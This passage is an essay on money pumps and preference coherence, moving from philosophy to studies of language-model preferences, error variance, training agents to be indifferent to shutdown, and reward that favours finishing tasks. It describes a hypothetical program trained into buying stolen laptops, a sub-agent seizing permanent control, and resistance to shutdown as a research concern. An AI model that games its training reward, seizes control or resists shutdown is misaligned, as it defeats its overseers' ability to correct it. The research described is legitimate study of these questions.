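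The bookmaker could settle the bets without knowing the answer by paying a dollar to anyone who hands in both tickets, since one of them must have won. But a single ticket would then be worthless, so a buyer who understands the rule would pay at most a dollar for the pair, however confused she is about Caesar.

### Friendship and money

In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Chang (2001) imagines a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a real friend would refuse and be indignant. On his view, these responses are part of what friendship is, so someone who would take the money has some other kind of relationship with Eve.

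Raz also thought that a friend must believe friendship and money are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He argued by elimination. If she believed the friendship was worse than the money, or just as good, that would not explain her high regard for it. If she believed it was better, that would explain why she won't sell it, but she should then be glad to buy a friendship for $99.99, and she isn't.

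Being incommensurable is different from being untradeable. Raz's standard example, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, is a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and people can swap one career for the other. If Raz is right about friendship, the friend has both a preferential gap and something she can't sell.

Chang doubts that he is right. Someone can judge that her friendship is worth more than a dollar and still be a friend. An ordinary ranking that puts avoiding a direct exchange first, friendship second and money third can also explain why people refuse to trade in either direction. This is a coherent process preference. And people may be unwilling to buy friends only because money can pay for the conditions in which a friendship might grow, but not for the shared history. Chang thinks a lonely yacht owner might well trade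 the yacht for a friend if God offered to alter the past to supply that history.

Whoever is right, a trader can't take someone through a cycle of trades by buying and selling her friendship with Eve. But Raz himself allows indirect exchanges. Many people move away from a friend for a better-paid job, and nobody is indignant. Suppose a woman who lives near Eve earns $50,000 and takes a job in another city for $60,000. Later she takes a job near Eve for $49,000, and they resume their friendship. If she can't rank the friendship against the money, both moves are permissible, yet she ends up with the same friend and $1,000 less a year. Like the owner of the egg, she has lost money and could have avoided the loss by remembering what she had turned down.

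### Barred exchanges

Many societies forbid selling votes or kidneys. *A Social-Status Rationale for Repugnant and Protected Market Transactions* (Harless and Pancs, 2018) models such rules by dividing goods into submarkets. People may trade goods within a submarket but not between submarkets, so a good alone in its submarket can't be traded.

A rule against trades between submarkets only partly protects someone from a money pump. Suppose favours form one submarket and commercial goods another, and someone has cyclic preferences over a lift to the airport, an evening of babysitting and help with moving house. Nobody may charge her cash to swap one favour for another, but a friend may ask for an extra ten minutes of her time at each swap, because that is also a favour. The rule protects her completely only if the submarket contains nothing else she could give up in exchange for a swap.

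The protection can also keep her from trades that would benefit her. Harless and Pancs prove that in their basic model, where everyone has the same tastes, merging submarkets leaves everyone at least as well off. For example, suppose Ana has three lifts and one jar of honey, Ben has one lift and three jars, and each values a bundle by multiplying the two numbers. If custom forbids them to swap lifts for honey, each keeps a bundle worth 3. Swapping one lift for one jar would give each of them two of both, worth 4.

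Harless and Pancs explain why a society might keep the rule anyway. They suppose that people care above all about not being surpassed in everything. A poor poet with a lively love life is better off in one respect than a rich financier with none, until the financier is allowed to pay for sex. This is a reason to forbid some trades even when everyone's preferences are coherent. The rule was not made to stop money pumps and may disappear for reasons unrelated to them.

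### The case for an exemption

The best argument for exempting untradeable states is that an agent that cannot move between them has no strategy for doing so, and therefore no dominated strategy. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, gives a version of this argument about the past, then argues against it. Most of us are time-biased, in that we prefer our pains to be behind us. On Monday a patient would rather have a two-hour operation on Thursday than a four-hour one on Tuesday. If she wakes on Wednesday with no memory of the day before, she will hope she has already had the four-hour one. Her preferences have reversed, but she cannot change which operation she had, so the inconsistency seems "immune from being a practical defect".

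Someone could accept this argument and still call the preferences irrational. Gustafsson's principle that there is no rational luck would make cyclic preferences over galaxies irrational, because an exploiter with a fast enough ship could exist. It is less clear that the principle applies to cyclic preferences over past events, because an exploiter would have to change the past.

### Trading with nature

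The exemption is narrower than the word "untradeable" suggests, because an agent can often use resources to change a state without a trading partner, as Omohundro's driver used petrol. *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets* (Chambers and Melkonyan, 2018) describes isolated farmers who can use their land and labour to prepare for different kinds of weather. If digging an irrigation channel costs a farmer $100 of income in a wet year and brings her an extra $150 in a dry one, she can exchange wet-year income for dry-year income at that rate without ever meeting a buyer.

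These private exchanges can also make trade with other people worthwhile. People with incomplete preferences and fixed incomes often refuse to bet with each other on the weather. Chambers and Melkonyan show that two farmers with the same land and the same preferences may gain from a bet if they can shift income between wet and dry years by their own efforts. Neither farmer ranks all the available plans, so they may choose different ones. Suppose one farmer can then turn $100 of wet-year income into $150 of dry-year income, while the other can turn it into only $120. Both gain if the first pays the second $130 in a dry year in return for $100 in a wet one.

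Cyclic preferences about friendship can use up a person's time even though friendship can't be traded. Suppose someone has cyclic preferences about which of three friends to be closest to. Each time she changes her mind, she spends a few evenings on one friend and neglects another. She can go round the cycle for years, losing more evenings each time, without anyone selling her anything. Many legal bans on trade fail to protect an agent for the same reason. A citizen with cyclic preferences over candidates can't buy votes, but she can spend every weekend campaigning for one candidate after another.

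### Insuring against the past

Nobody can change the past, but someone can offer a deal whose result depends on it. Dougherty uses such deals to turn the time-biased patient into what he calls a pain pump. She will have one of two courses of surgery, with equal probability, and on Wednesday she won't be able to remember whether she had an operation on Tuesday. Someone offers her one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, and each pill changes how long she will be in pain on Thursday.

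| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Pain on Tuesday | 4 hours | None |
| Pain on Thursday | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Effect of Monday's pill | 29 minutes less | 31 minutes more |
| Effect of Wednesday's pill | 30 minutes more | 30 minutes less |
| Effect of both pills | 1 minute more | 1 minute more |

She is also averse to risk, so she will accept a little more pain on average to bring the best and worst results closer together. On Monday all the pain is in the future, and the early course is the worse prospect, with five hours against three. The first pill halves the difference and adds only a minute on average, so she takes it. On Wednesday any pain from the day before is over, and the late course is now the worse prospect, with three hours and 31 minutes to come against 31 minutes. The second pill changes these to three hours and one minute against one hour and one minute. This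 narrows the difference without changing the average, so she takes it too. Whichever course she is on, the two pills together give her an extra minute of pain and no benefit.

The patient ends up worse off even if she knows about both pills, because on each day she prefers to take the pill on offer whether or not she takes the other. Dougherty compares her position to a prisoner's dilemma between the patient on Monday and the patient on Wednesday. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each do what is best for them whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The patient could avoid this if she could bind herself on Monday to refuse the second pill.

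The pump works only if she is both time-biased and risk-averse. If she didn't mind risk, she would refuse the first pill because it adds to her expected pain. If she cared about past pain as much as future pain, the early course would still be the worse one on Wednesday, so she would refuse the second pill because it increases the difference between the courses. Dougherty hesitantly concludes that time bias is the irrational preference. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?*, a later reply, argues that even if the combination is irrational, we should not infer that either preference is irrational on its own.

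The need for risk aversion suggests a limit on bundling. A deal can exploit a preference about a fixed state only if that state affects how much the agent values something she can still get. For a patient who minded every future minute equally, what she had already been through would make no difference. Likewise, if someone's wish that a galaxy were ring-shaped doesn't affect how much she wants money, a trader who offers her money that depends on the galaxy's shape will learn her beliefs about the shape but not her wish.

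The agent must also not know which state she is in, or she has nothing to insure against. The state must also leave some trace that determines who gets what. The pills meet this condition because the two courses involve different operations on Thursday. Caesar's hairs have left no trace that a pill or a contract could depend on.

Preferences about the past can also affect what people do without any insurance. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty 2015) describes Victoria, who minds one hour of future discomfort as much as five hours of past discomfort. On Saturday she decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing litter from a riverbank would be a fair contribution. On Sunday she works the five hours, but once they are past she counts them as one and thinks she should do more. If she kept redoing the sum, she would not go home until she had worked for 25 hours. The riverbank would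 be cleaner, so this is not a dominated strategy. But she would have worked five times as long as she thought fair on Saturday, because of a preference about past hours, which nobody can give back to her.

### A galaxy within reach

States that nobody can trade today may become tradeable. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an essay about the long-term future, a million people each own a distant galaxy, as they would any other property, and decide how to use it. Each would rather use it for personal ends, but all of them might be better off if they agreed to spend their galaxies on things they all value.

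Suppose an agent prefers a ring-shaped galaxy to a spiral, a cluster to a ring, and a spiral to a cluster. As long as the agent can only wonder about the galaxy's shape, this cycle costs it no money. A better telescope would let it bet on the shape, and those bets might reveal incoherent beliefs, but the agent still could not pay to have one shape instead of another.

Then the agent builds a probe that can rearrange the stars. The probe can approach from three directions, each of which leads to a different arrangement, and every change of course uses one unit of fuel. It sets out to make a spiral with 30 units of spare fuel. The agent prefers a ring to a spiral, so it changes the probe's course. It also prefers a cluster to a ring and a spiral to a cluster, so it changes course twice more. The probe is now back on its original course with 27 spare units left. After ten such rounds it has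 none, and it makes the spiral it set out to make.

As with the budget that expires at midnight, this is a waste only if the agent had another use for the fuel, such as powering something in the new galaxy. The agent might have saved some of it by looking ahead, but like the mother with the coin, it would have to know which chance to change course was its last.

Before it had a probe, the agent may have had too little reason to remove the cycle. If it thought there was a 1% chance of ever building a probe, and expected the cycle to waste 30 units of fuel if it did, then removing the cycle would save 0.3 units on average. That may not justify the effort of working out which preference to give up. The agent could also wait, since the cycle would waste no fuel before the launch. It has more reason to act early if it expects to be unable to change its preferences later, or to forget about the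 problem.

More capability will not make every state tradeable. Nobody will ever be able to reach a galaxy that is receding too fast or count the hairs on Caesar's head. Forethought also favours encouraging evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which agents who can't affect each other may still cooperate because each can treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Even if this works, it would be an unlikely setting for a money pump, since nobody could make an offer, hear the answer and then make another.

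### Empty or unconstrained

On Bales's behavioural reading, a preference is a disposition to choose, and like the fragility of the glass in the padded box, it can exist without ever showing itself. So if the agent would have burned fuel going from one arrangement of the galaxy to the next, it already had cyclic preferences before it had a probe, but was safe from their consequences.

The behavioural reading is harder to apply to preferences about the past. A blog post, *Preferring Pains to be Past* (2007), argues that no possible choice could reveal a preference for a longer pain in the past over a shorter one to come. It is then hard to see what the preference is, beyond the relief we feel on learning that an operation is over. A choice involving time travel or divine intervention might give it some content, but if we rule out such impossible choices, the preference is empty and exploitation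 has nothing to correct.

Dougherty rejects this reading because he prefers that the First World War had not happened but is not disposed to choose anything about it. He has no alternative definition of preference, but suggests that preferences are rankings we endorse as guides to both action and emotion. Victoria's regrets illustrate the emotional part. She has a free hour on Saturday and can sunbathe, which is worth 10 to her, or mow the lawn, which is worth 5 (15 for the result minus 10 for the effort), so she sunbathes. Afterwards, she divides the values of the pleasure and the effort by five because both are in the past. Sunbathing is now worth 2 and mowing 13, so she wishes she had mowed the lawn.

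Victoria can't act on this wish, but it still affects how she feels and may also affect later choices. Dougherty cites an argument by Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan that time-biased people who want to avoid regret will sometimes give up a larger benefit now for a smaller one later.

Phillips (2021) allows for both views in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*. In a behavioural sense, someone can prefer sitting on a round square to standing on a round triangle just by ticking a box on a questionnaire. In the mental sense, a preference is a conscious state that represents its objects and connects with the person's beliefs and desires, and perhaps nobody can represent a round square well enough to have such a preference. Phillips holds that a preference can be rational or irrational only if the person could in principle represent both options and judge their value on that basis.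 She argues that no preference for past over future pain meets this condition, so these preferences are exempt from all rational criticism, whether or not anyone could trade on them.

People at least give consistent answers about the past. Phillips reports that Latham and colleagues found people still prefer their pains to be in the past when asked to suppose that they could affect what has happened. This is some evidence that the attitude is stable, but people have nothing at stake when they answer a questionnaire, and we can't check their answers by offering them the real choice.

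Philosophers have a similar dispute about value. According to Chang, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that a comparison with no practical function is neither true nor false. On this view, it would be silly to ask whether a bad poem is better than some subway graffiti. Chang replies that a judge in a youth art contest might have to decide that, and that she can't think of any comparison that would be useless in every possible choice. Dougherty's pill example allows the same reply for many preferences about the past. Before he described it, hardly anyone would have thought that the patient's hopes about Tuesday could affect what she swallowed on Wednesday.

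The mental view seems right about people, who plainly care about things they can't change. It also explains how a preference can be real even though exploitation can put no pressure on it. The behavioural view is more useful for predicting what an agent will do. On that view, the preferences safest from exploitation matter least, because they affect no choice. The difficult cases are preferences that are safe only for now. Two agents, one with a settled ranking of galaxies and the other with cyclic preferences among them, might behave identically for a century, and an observer who saw only their choices could not tell them apart until one started changing course.

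## The pressures on AI agents and what has been measured

An agent that burns fuel rearranging a galaxy will carry on unless something makes it stop. Grace describes three ways an AI system might become more coherent. The agent may have a reason to reform its own preferences, its makers may have a reason to design or select a more coherent agent, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She works through only the first and expects the other two to be similar. But these pressures do not all affect the same preferences, because the agent, its makers and its rivals count different things as losses.

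### Self-reform, selection and competition

An agent that reforms itself removes the inconsistencies that leave it worse off by its own standards, so this pressure affects about the same preferences as exploitation does. The agent has a reason to break a cycle in its preferences over fruit, but no reason to fill a preferential gap or to stop enjoying the waiter's runs. Grace isn't sure that a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, though she guesses that such creatures often do.

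She also doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution have not stopped people from choosing inconsistently in the Allais paradox. This is weak evidence about machines, since computers have managed some things much faster than evolution did. Other forces may also have pushed people away from coherence, since hypocrisy, for example, can benefit a social animal.

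If reform does happen, Grace expects it to make an agent pursue its goals more forcefully. Two people who take turns driving and want to go to different places will get less far in any direction than either would alone. A company that rotates between three chief executives may try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next. AI systems probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks, so she thinks reform will usually make them pursue those things more shrewdly, and will rarely produce an agent that wants one exact series of twitches.

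The second route is through an agent's makers. Bales describes three sources of pressure: people work to make systems more capable, they keep and improve the best systems and drop the rest, and they use AI to produce training data or find better training methods. Makers judge an agent by their own standards, so they may remove a preference that does the agent no harm, such as an assistant's taste for sending waiters to the kitchen.

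Competition works against whatever makes an agent lose, which need not be incoherence, as one commenter pointed out on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a forum post about a study of AI errors. A less coherent agent may still beat its rival if it is much more intelligent. An agent with limited effort available may also get more of what it wants by acting on muddled preferences than by sorting them out first. The commenter added that sorting them out becomes more worthwhile as an agent's goals become more open-ended.

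### The price of full immunity

Some successful institutions remain exploitable. Bales points out that companies face ruthless competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors are choosing a city for a new office. Alice ranks Hull first, then Leeds, then York. Bob's order is Leeds, York, Hull, and Carol's is York, Hull, Leeds. Majorities prefer Leeds to York, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds, so the board's preferences form a cycle even though each director's ranking is coherent.

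In principle, a landlord could charge the board for moving around the three cities. Bales infers that this kind of exploitation causes little trouble in practice, or that the benefits of voting outweigh it. Successive democratic governments can likewise have preferences that together form a cycle, yet democracies remain competitive with other states. He treats these cases as only suggestive, and one could reply that a board can refuse to reopen a decision.

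Greater intelligence may even make coherence harder. Bales cites the observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. An agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Ten options form 120 sets of three in which preferences could cycle, while 100 options form 161,700.

Removing every inconsistency from a system takes effort that developers could instead spend teaching it about finance, which might protect it better against people who understand the stock market. Developers would avoid this trade-off only if they had enough resources to improve everything at once.

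Maximising expected utility also takes a lot of computation. If an agent describes the world with 30 yes-or-no facts, it has to consider more than a billion possible states. Some researchers argue that no feasible system could act as if it maximised expected utility in all cases, because that would require solving the same intractable problem by some other means. Bales thinks this goes too far. An agent that uses only ten of the facts has 1,024 states to consider, though it will miss some distinctions that matter. It could also use a method that only approximately maximises expected utility.

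The cost that an incoherent agent itself might care about arises when it designs a successor. Suppose the agent with cyclic preferences over fruit builds a successor that ranks apples above pears and pears above quinces, and also apples above quinces. The successor will pay a cent to swap a quince for an apple. But its maker prefers the quince, so from the maker's point of view the successor has paid to make things worse. Any successor without the cycle must lack at least one of the maker's strict preferences. (Bales assumes that the maker cares about what happens to the fruit whoever owns it.)

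Bales rejects the claim that advanced AI systems will be fully immune to exploitation, both because of these drawbacks and because, he argues, purely hypothetical exploitation does no harm. He thinks pressure may still push them closer to immunity, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious risk. In a world full of people, these situations may include the tricks that people can play on them.

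### What optimisation may miss

Yudkowsky gave 85% probability to his claim that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us. One of his readers came up with three ways it could turn out to be false.

The first is that nobody can train or test an agent in every possible situation. An agent that behaves coherently in a familiar market may stop doing so in one very different from those in its training. Training on a wide enough range of situations might instead produce an agent that explicitly calculates expected utility and keeps doing so everywhere. Its behaviour would be coherent in new situations, but we might have no idea what it would prefer there.

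An agent may also lack the computing power to find its inconsistencies. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, suggested keeping AI systems safe by making them use computation sparingly. When computation is expensive, an agent can do better by tolerating an inconsistency than by removing it. But as the price of computation falls, developers would have to act as if it were still expensive, and the first to stop might gain a large advantage.

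Finally, the makers may want the agent to stay incoherent, perhaps because they don't know an acceptable way to make it coherent. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley proposed that an AI system uncertain about morality should pick a moral theory at random for each decision. Such a system could reverse its choices from one day to the next. But it might not stay incoherent, because the part that represents one theory could use its turn to take control permanently, or several parts could agree to merge, much as Wentworth and Lorell's pizza eaters agreed to give up their vetoes.

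Developers' wishes matter most for the preferences examined here. A developer who wants an agent to have gaps or constraints has a reason to check that further training hasn't removed them. Competition can weaken that reason if agents without them do more profitable work.

### Pressures that need no exploiter

The strongest case for expecting goal-directed AI rests on what long projects require, not on money pumps. Byrnes defends the possibility of process preferences, but he expects powerful AI systems to have some preferences about the distant future. Building a factory or inventing a medicine takes many steps that are worth taking only because of what they lead to. A system with no preference about later results would have little reason to choose those steps over others. If developers reward systems for completing long projects, they will tend to get systems that have preferences about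 how projects turn out, whether or not anyone tries to exploit those systems.

Byrnes's argument is about what an agent's preferences concern, and it leaves their structure fairly open. An agent can work for a year towards a new medicine and still have a preferential gap between two medicines it might develop. It can also want to finish the project while refusing to falsify the results. The argument gives reason to expect future-state preferences alongside process preferences, but no reason to expect the process preferences to disappear.

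Selection for resources can make some preferences disappear, or at least matter less. Suppose two AI-run companies start with the same capital and can both earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of its earnings on running its business in a way it values for its own sake, so it grows by 8% a year. After 50 years, the first company has about two and a half times as much capital as the second, though nobody has exploited either and both may have coherent preferences.

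The slower company is still about 47 times as large as when it started. It disappears only if the two compete for something limited, such as customers or land, and size helps them win. Selection for resources therefore affects some preferences that exploitation cannot, but its effect depends on how much those preferences reduce a company's resources. A preference about the First World War doesn't reduce them at all, and neither does a gap between two options that use the same resources. A constraint against buying stolen laptops may cost a company a lot of money, or may even earn back what it costs by attracting customers.

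Grace similarly suggests that coherence arguments may not apply to creatures that have only behavioural tendencies and no real preferences, but that competition would probably still push them to be consistent in how they value the resources they need to survive. This coherence would cover money, fuel and computing power, the resources used to measure losses from a money pump, but it needn't extend to everything the creatures' behaviour affects.

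### What forced choices can show

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of 23 language models, the systems behind chatbots. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model chose each one.

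They then fitted a utility function with some noise in it. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

The function Φ turns the difference into a probability, which is one half when the two averages are equal. This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if every choice were a coin toss.

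Mazeika and colleagues also found that as models became more capable, the utility they gave to a gamble came closer to its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These results suggest that the stated preferences of larger models come closer to those of an expected utility maximiser, although nobody had tried to exploit the models. Developers are unlikely to have chosen some of these preferences. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

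The evidence on completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues mention preferential gaps, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" will pick one whether or not it has a preference. They used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness and found that larger models gave more confident answers. Decisiveness is a different property, though, because complete preferences can include any number of ties.

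Forced choices could still reveal a gap if the researchers applied Thornley's test and made one option slightly better. Here is how often two agents would choose the first option in each pair, if both choose at random when they lack a preference.

| Pair | Indifferent between egg and album | Gap between egg and album |
|---|---|---|
| Egg or album | 50% | 50% |
| Egg plus $1 or egg | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
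| Album plus $1 or album | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Egg plus $1 or album | Nearly 100% | 50% |
| Album plus $1 or egg | Nearly 100% | 50% |

No choice of averages and variances in the formula fits the last column. Giving the album a very large variance would explain why the egg plus a dollar beats it only half the time. But the album plus a dollar beats the album alone nearly every time, so the dollar would have to add a great deal of utility to outweigh that variance. The album plus a dollar would then nearly always beat the egg too, which it does not. A gap would therefore make the formula fit worse if the list contained enough pairs of this kind, but a list of 500 varied outcomes is unlikely to contain many. The test would also miss an agent that always settles the gap in the same way, for example by choosing the album, because its answers would look like a preference.

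### One ranking or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for inconsistencies that ordinary noise cannot explain. Seven models compared every pair within each of four 50-item lists, choosing which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The study varied the wording, the order and the labels.

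Suppose a single ranking produces a model's choices and every item is equally noisy. If the model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. All seven models broke this rule more than noise would predict, on every list. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

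This does not quite contradict *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.), whose formula allows some outcomes to be noisier than others and so can fit some choices that break the rule. A model can also have few cycles overall but more than chance would produce.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws one of them each time it answers. They compare the model to a parliament. The directors choosing a city show how a group can be inconsistent even when each member is consistent. On the moral dilemmas, their method estimated the equivalent of nearly four rankings for GPT-OSS 20B but only one for Gemma 4 31B. On jokes, it estimated about three for Gemma. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did.

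I would be cautious about treating these rankings as separate sets of values, since it took nearly five to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations. Patchy knowledge may explain that better than disagreement does. The method also becomes less reliable at around five rankings. And it found a single ranking in several cases where the models had broken the rule, so something other than multiple rankings must be causing those inconsistencies.

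A preferential gap would break the same rule. An agent with the gap in the table nearly always chooses the egg plus a dollar over the egg, and chooses the egg over the album half the time. The rule therefore requires it to choose the egg plus a dollar over the album nearly always, but it does so only half the time. A model would give exactly the same answers if it picked with equal probability between two rankings, one that puts both eggs first and one that puts both albums first. Wentworth's committee had two members with these rankings, but each could veto a change. If a randomly chosen member decides alone, a patient trader can profit, as he did from the egg owner who tossed a coin.

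Averaging can also hide cycles. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson and Song (2026) found that when they combined a model's answers to moral choices, the result was transitive but matched none of the individual sets of answers. For example, suppose someone asks a model three times to compare honesty, kindness and loyalty.

| | Honesty or kindness | Kindness or loyalty | Honesty or loyalty |
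|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Honesty | Kindness | Loyalty |
| Second set | Honesty | Loyalty | Honesty |
| Third set | Kindness | Kindness | Honesty |
| Majority | Honesty | Kindness | Honesty |

The majority answers give a consistent ranking of honesty, kindness and loyalty. No single set of answers gives that ranking, and the first set is a cycle. A trader deals with the answers a model gives on a particular occasion, so the majority ranking would not protect the model.

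Further training doesn't necessarily remove cycles either. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) reports tests of ten Llama models on choices between gambles. The few violations all came from versions further trained to chat or follow instructions, not from the base models. All ten models are old and fairly small, but the result is evidence against the idea that developers always train inconsistency away.

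*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports that models' economic choices change with how the options are presented. If such choices form a cycle, a trader can take money from the person who delegated the decision. That person then has a reason to fix the model, even if the model has no preference for money.

All of these experiments infer preferences from separate questions. To test a money pump directly, researchers would have to give a model something to trade, let it see its earlier trades and charge it for each swap. There seems to be no published test of this kind, so nobody knows how often current models would keep paying for swaps until they were back to the item they started with, or how soon they would detect the cycle.

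### Preferences that don't motivate

A model's answers may be poor predictors of what it will work for. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first used the same kind of forced choices as Mazeika and colleagues to infer how each of seven models ranked outcomes. The utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

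| Difference between the prompts | How often the panel preferred the first | Clear effects, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urging the model to do well or not | 76.8% | 25 |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

The models clearly wrote better when the prompt urged them to, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked highly made no detectable difference. On Bales's behavioural reading, these models had stable preferences between outcomes that did not carry over to their work.

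This limits what we can infer about exploitation from coherent answers. A trader profits only if the model will give something up to get its stated preference. Writing better is one way of giving something up, and models might respond differently when they control money or have a long task to finish. Researchers need to test those cases separately.

### Variance in errors

A much-discussed study uses the word "incoherence" for something else. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems that fail will do so by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not. Their measure is

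error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose a model answers a four-option question 30 times. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, its error-incoherence (the share of its squared error that comes from variance) is 0. If it is right 27 times and gives each of the three wrong answers once, its error-incoherence is about 0.93.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In larger Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions but tended to make up a larger share on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent that acts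 in the world often can't take back its first attempt.

None of this measures whether preferences are coherent in the sense used here. If the dean's candidate paid for the same three swaps every time, her error would have no variance, even though her preferences form a cycle. An expected utility maximiser that is indifferent between several wrong answers might choose among them at random and show high variance.

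*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by the forum user RobertM, objects that the measure ignores the size of the total error, so a nearly perfect model counts as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors are random. One of the researchers agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. A longer reply also defended the paper on the grounds that AI companies work hard to reduce the total error but put no real pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. If so, the companies are selecting for success, and any consistency they get is a by-product.

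*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that models' answers vary more after longer reasoning. Harder questions take longer, so the original researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question, and the long ones still varied more. But a short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while longer arguments can support more. The pattern might then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

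### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley and colleagues have deliberately tried to create gaps in agents' preferences. Thornley wants agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, so that they won't give anything up to change when it happens. In the experiments, simple agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that delays shutdown. Within a series of runs, the reward shrinks each time an agent repeats an earlier run's length.

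Suppose each repetition cuts the reward for that length by 10%. An agent that chooses the long run ten times in a row earns about 6.5 units, while choosing five long runs and five short ones earns about 8.2. The agent doesn't know which lengths it chose earlier in the series, so it does best by choosing between them at random. The reward also counts coins as a share of the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Adding coins to the long run therefore gives the agent no reason to favour it, which is what a gap requires.

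Agents trained in this way learned to collect coins effectively and to choose between lengths nearly at random, whereas agents given ordinary reward favoured one length. This shows that training can maintain a gap as well as remove one. The agents are very simple, though, and the patient trader exploits random choice, so a capable agent would also need something like Thornley's policy of remembering what it has turned down. The result also depends on the reward, so we can't infer from it whether a gap would survive later training that only rewards finishing a task.

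### Rewards for finishing the task

Training for results can weaken a constraint even when no one is exploiting the agent. Suppose the laptop program earns 1 unit of reward for each completed order and nothing for refusing one. It loses 20 units if an inspector finds that it bought a stolen laptop. If inspectors catch 10% of these purchases, buying a stolen laptop earns 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1 on average, so training supports the constraint. If they catch 3%, it earns 1 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.4, so training teaches the program to buy stolen laptops.

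The program's trainers have rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. Nobody has offered the program a money pump or found a cycle in its preferences. Barrington's proposal to penalise risky acts whatever their outcome helps only if the trainers can recognise those acts.

Hägele and colleagues give a reason to expect this problem to become relatively more important. They divide bias into two parts, one from failing to learn the training objective and one from choosing the wrong objective. More capable models may have less variance and less of the first kind of bias, but a mistake in the objective would remain. They believe their own tasks contained no serious mistakes of this kind, so their results do not show how large the problem is.

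Some evidence suggests that trained aversions can affect a model's work even when its ranked preferences don't. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a winning entry would fund something harmful. Some refused to write. When they did write, the panel preferred their entry to one with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, so the models apparently did worse work for a cause their training had taught them to reject. But each test was a single piece of writing, and nobody rewarded the models for finishing it. To find out whether such an aversion would last, researchers could train two copies of the same model on long tasks, reward only one for finishing, and compare how often each refuses.
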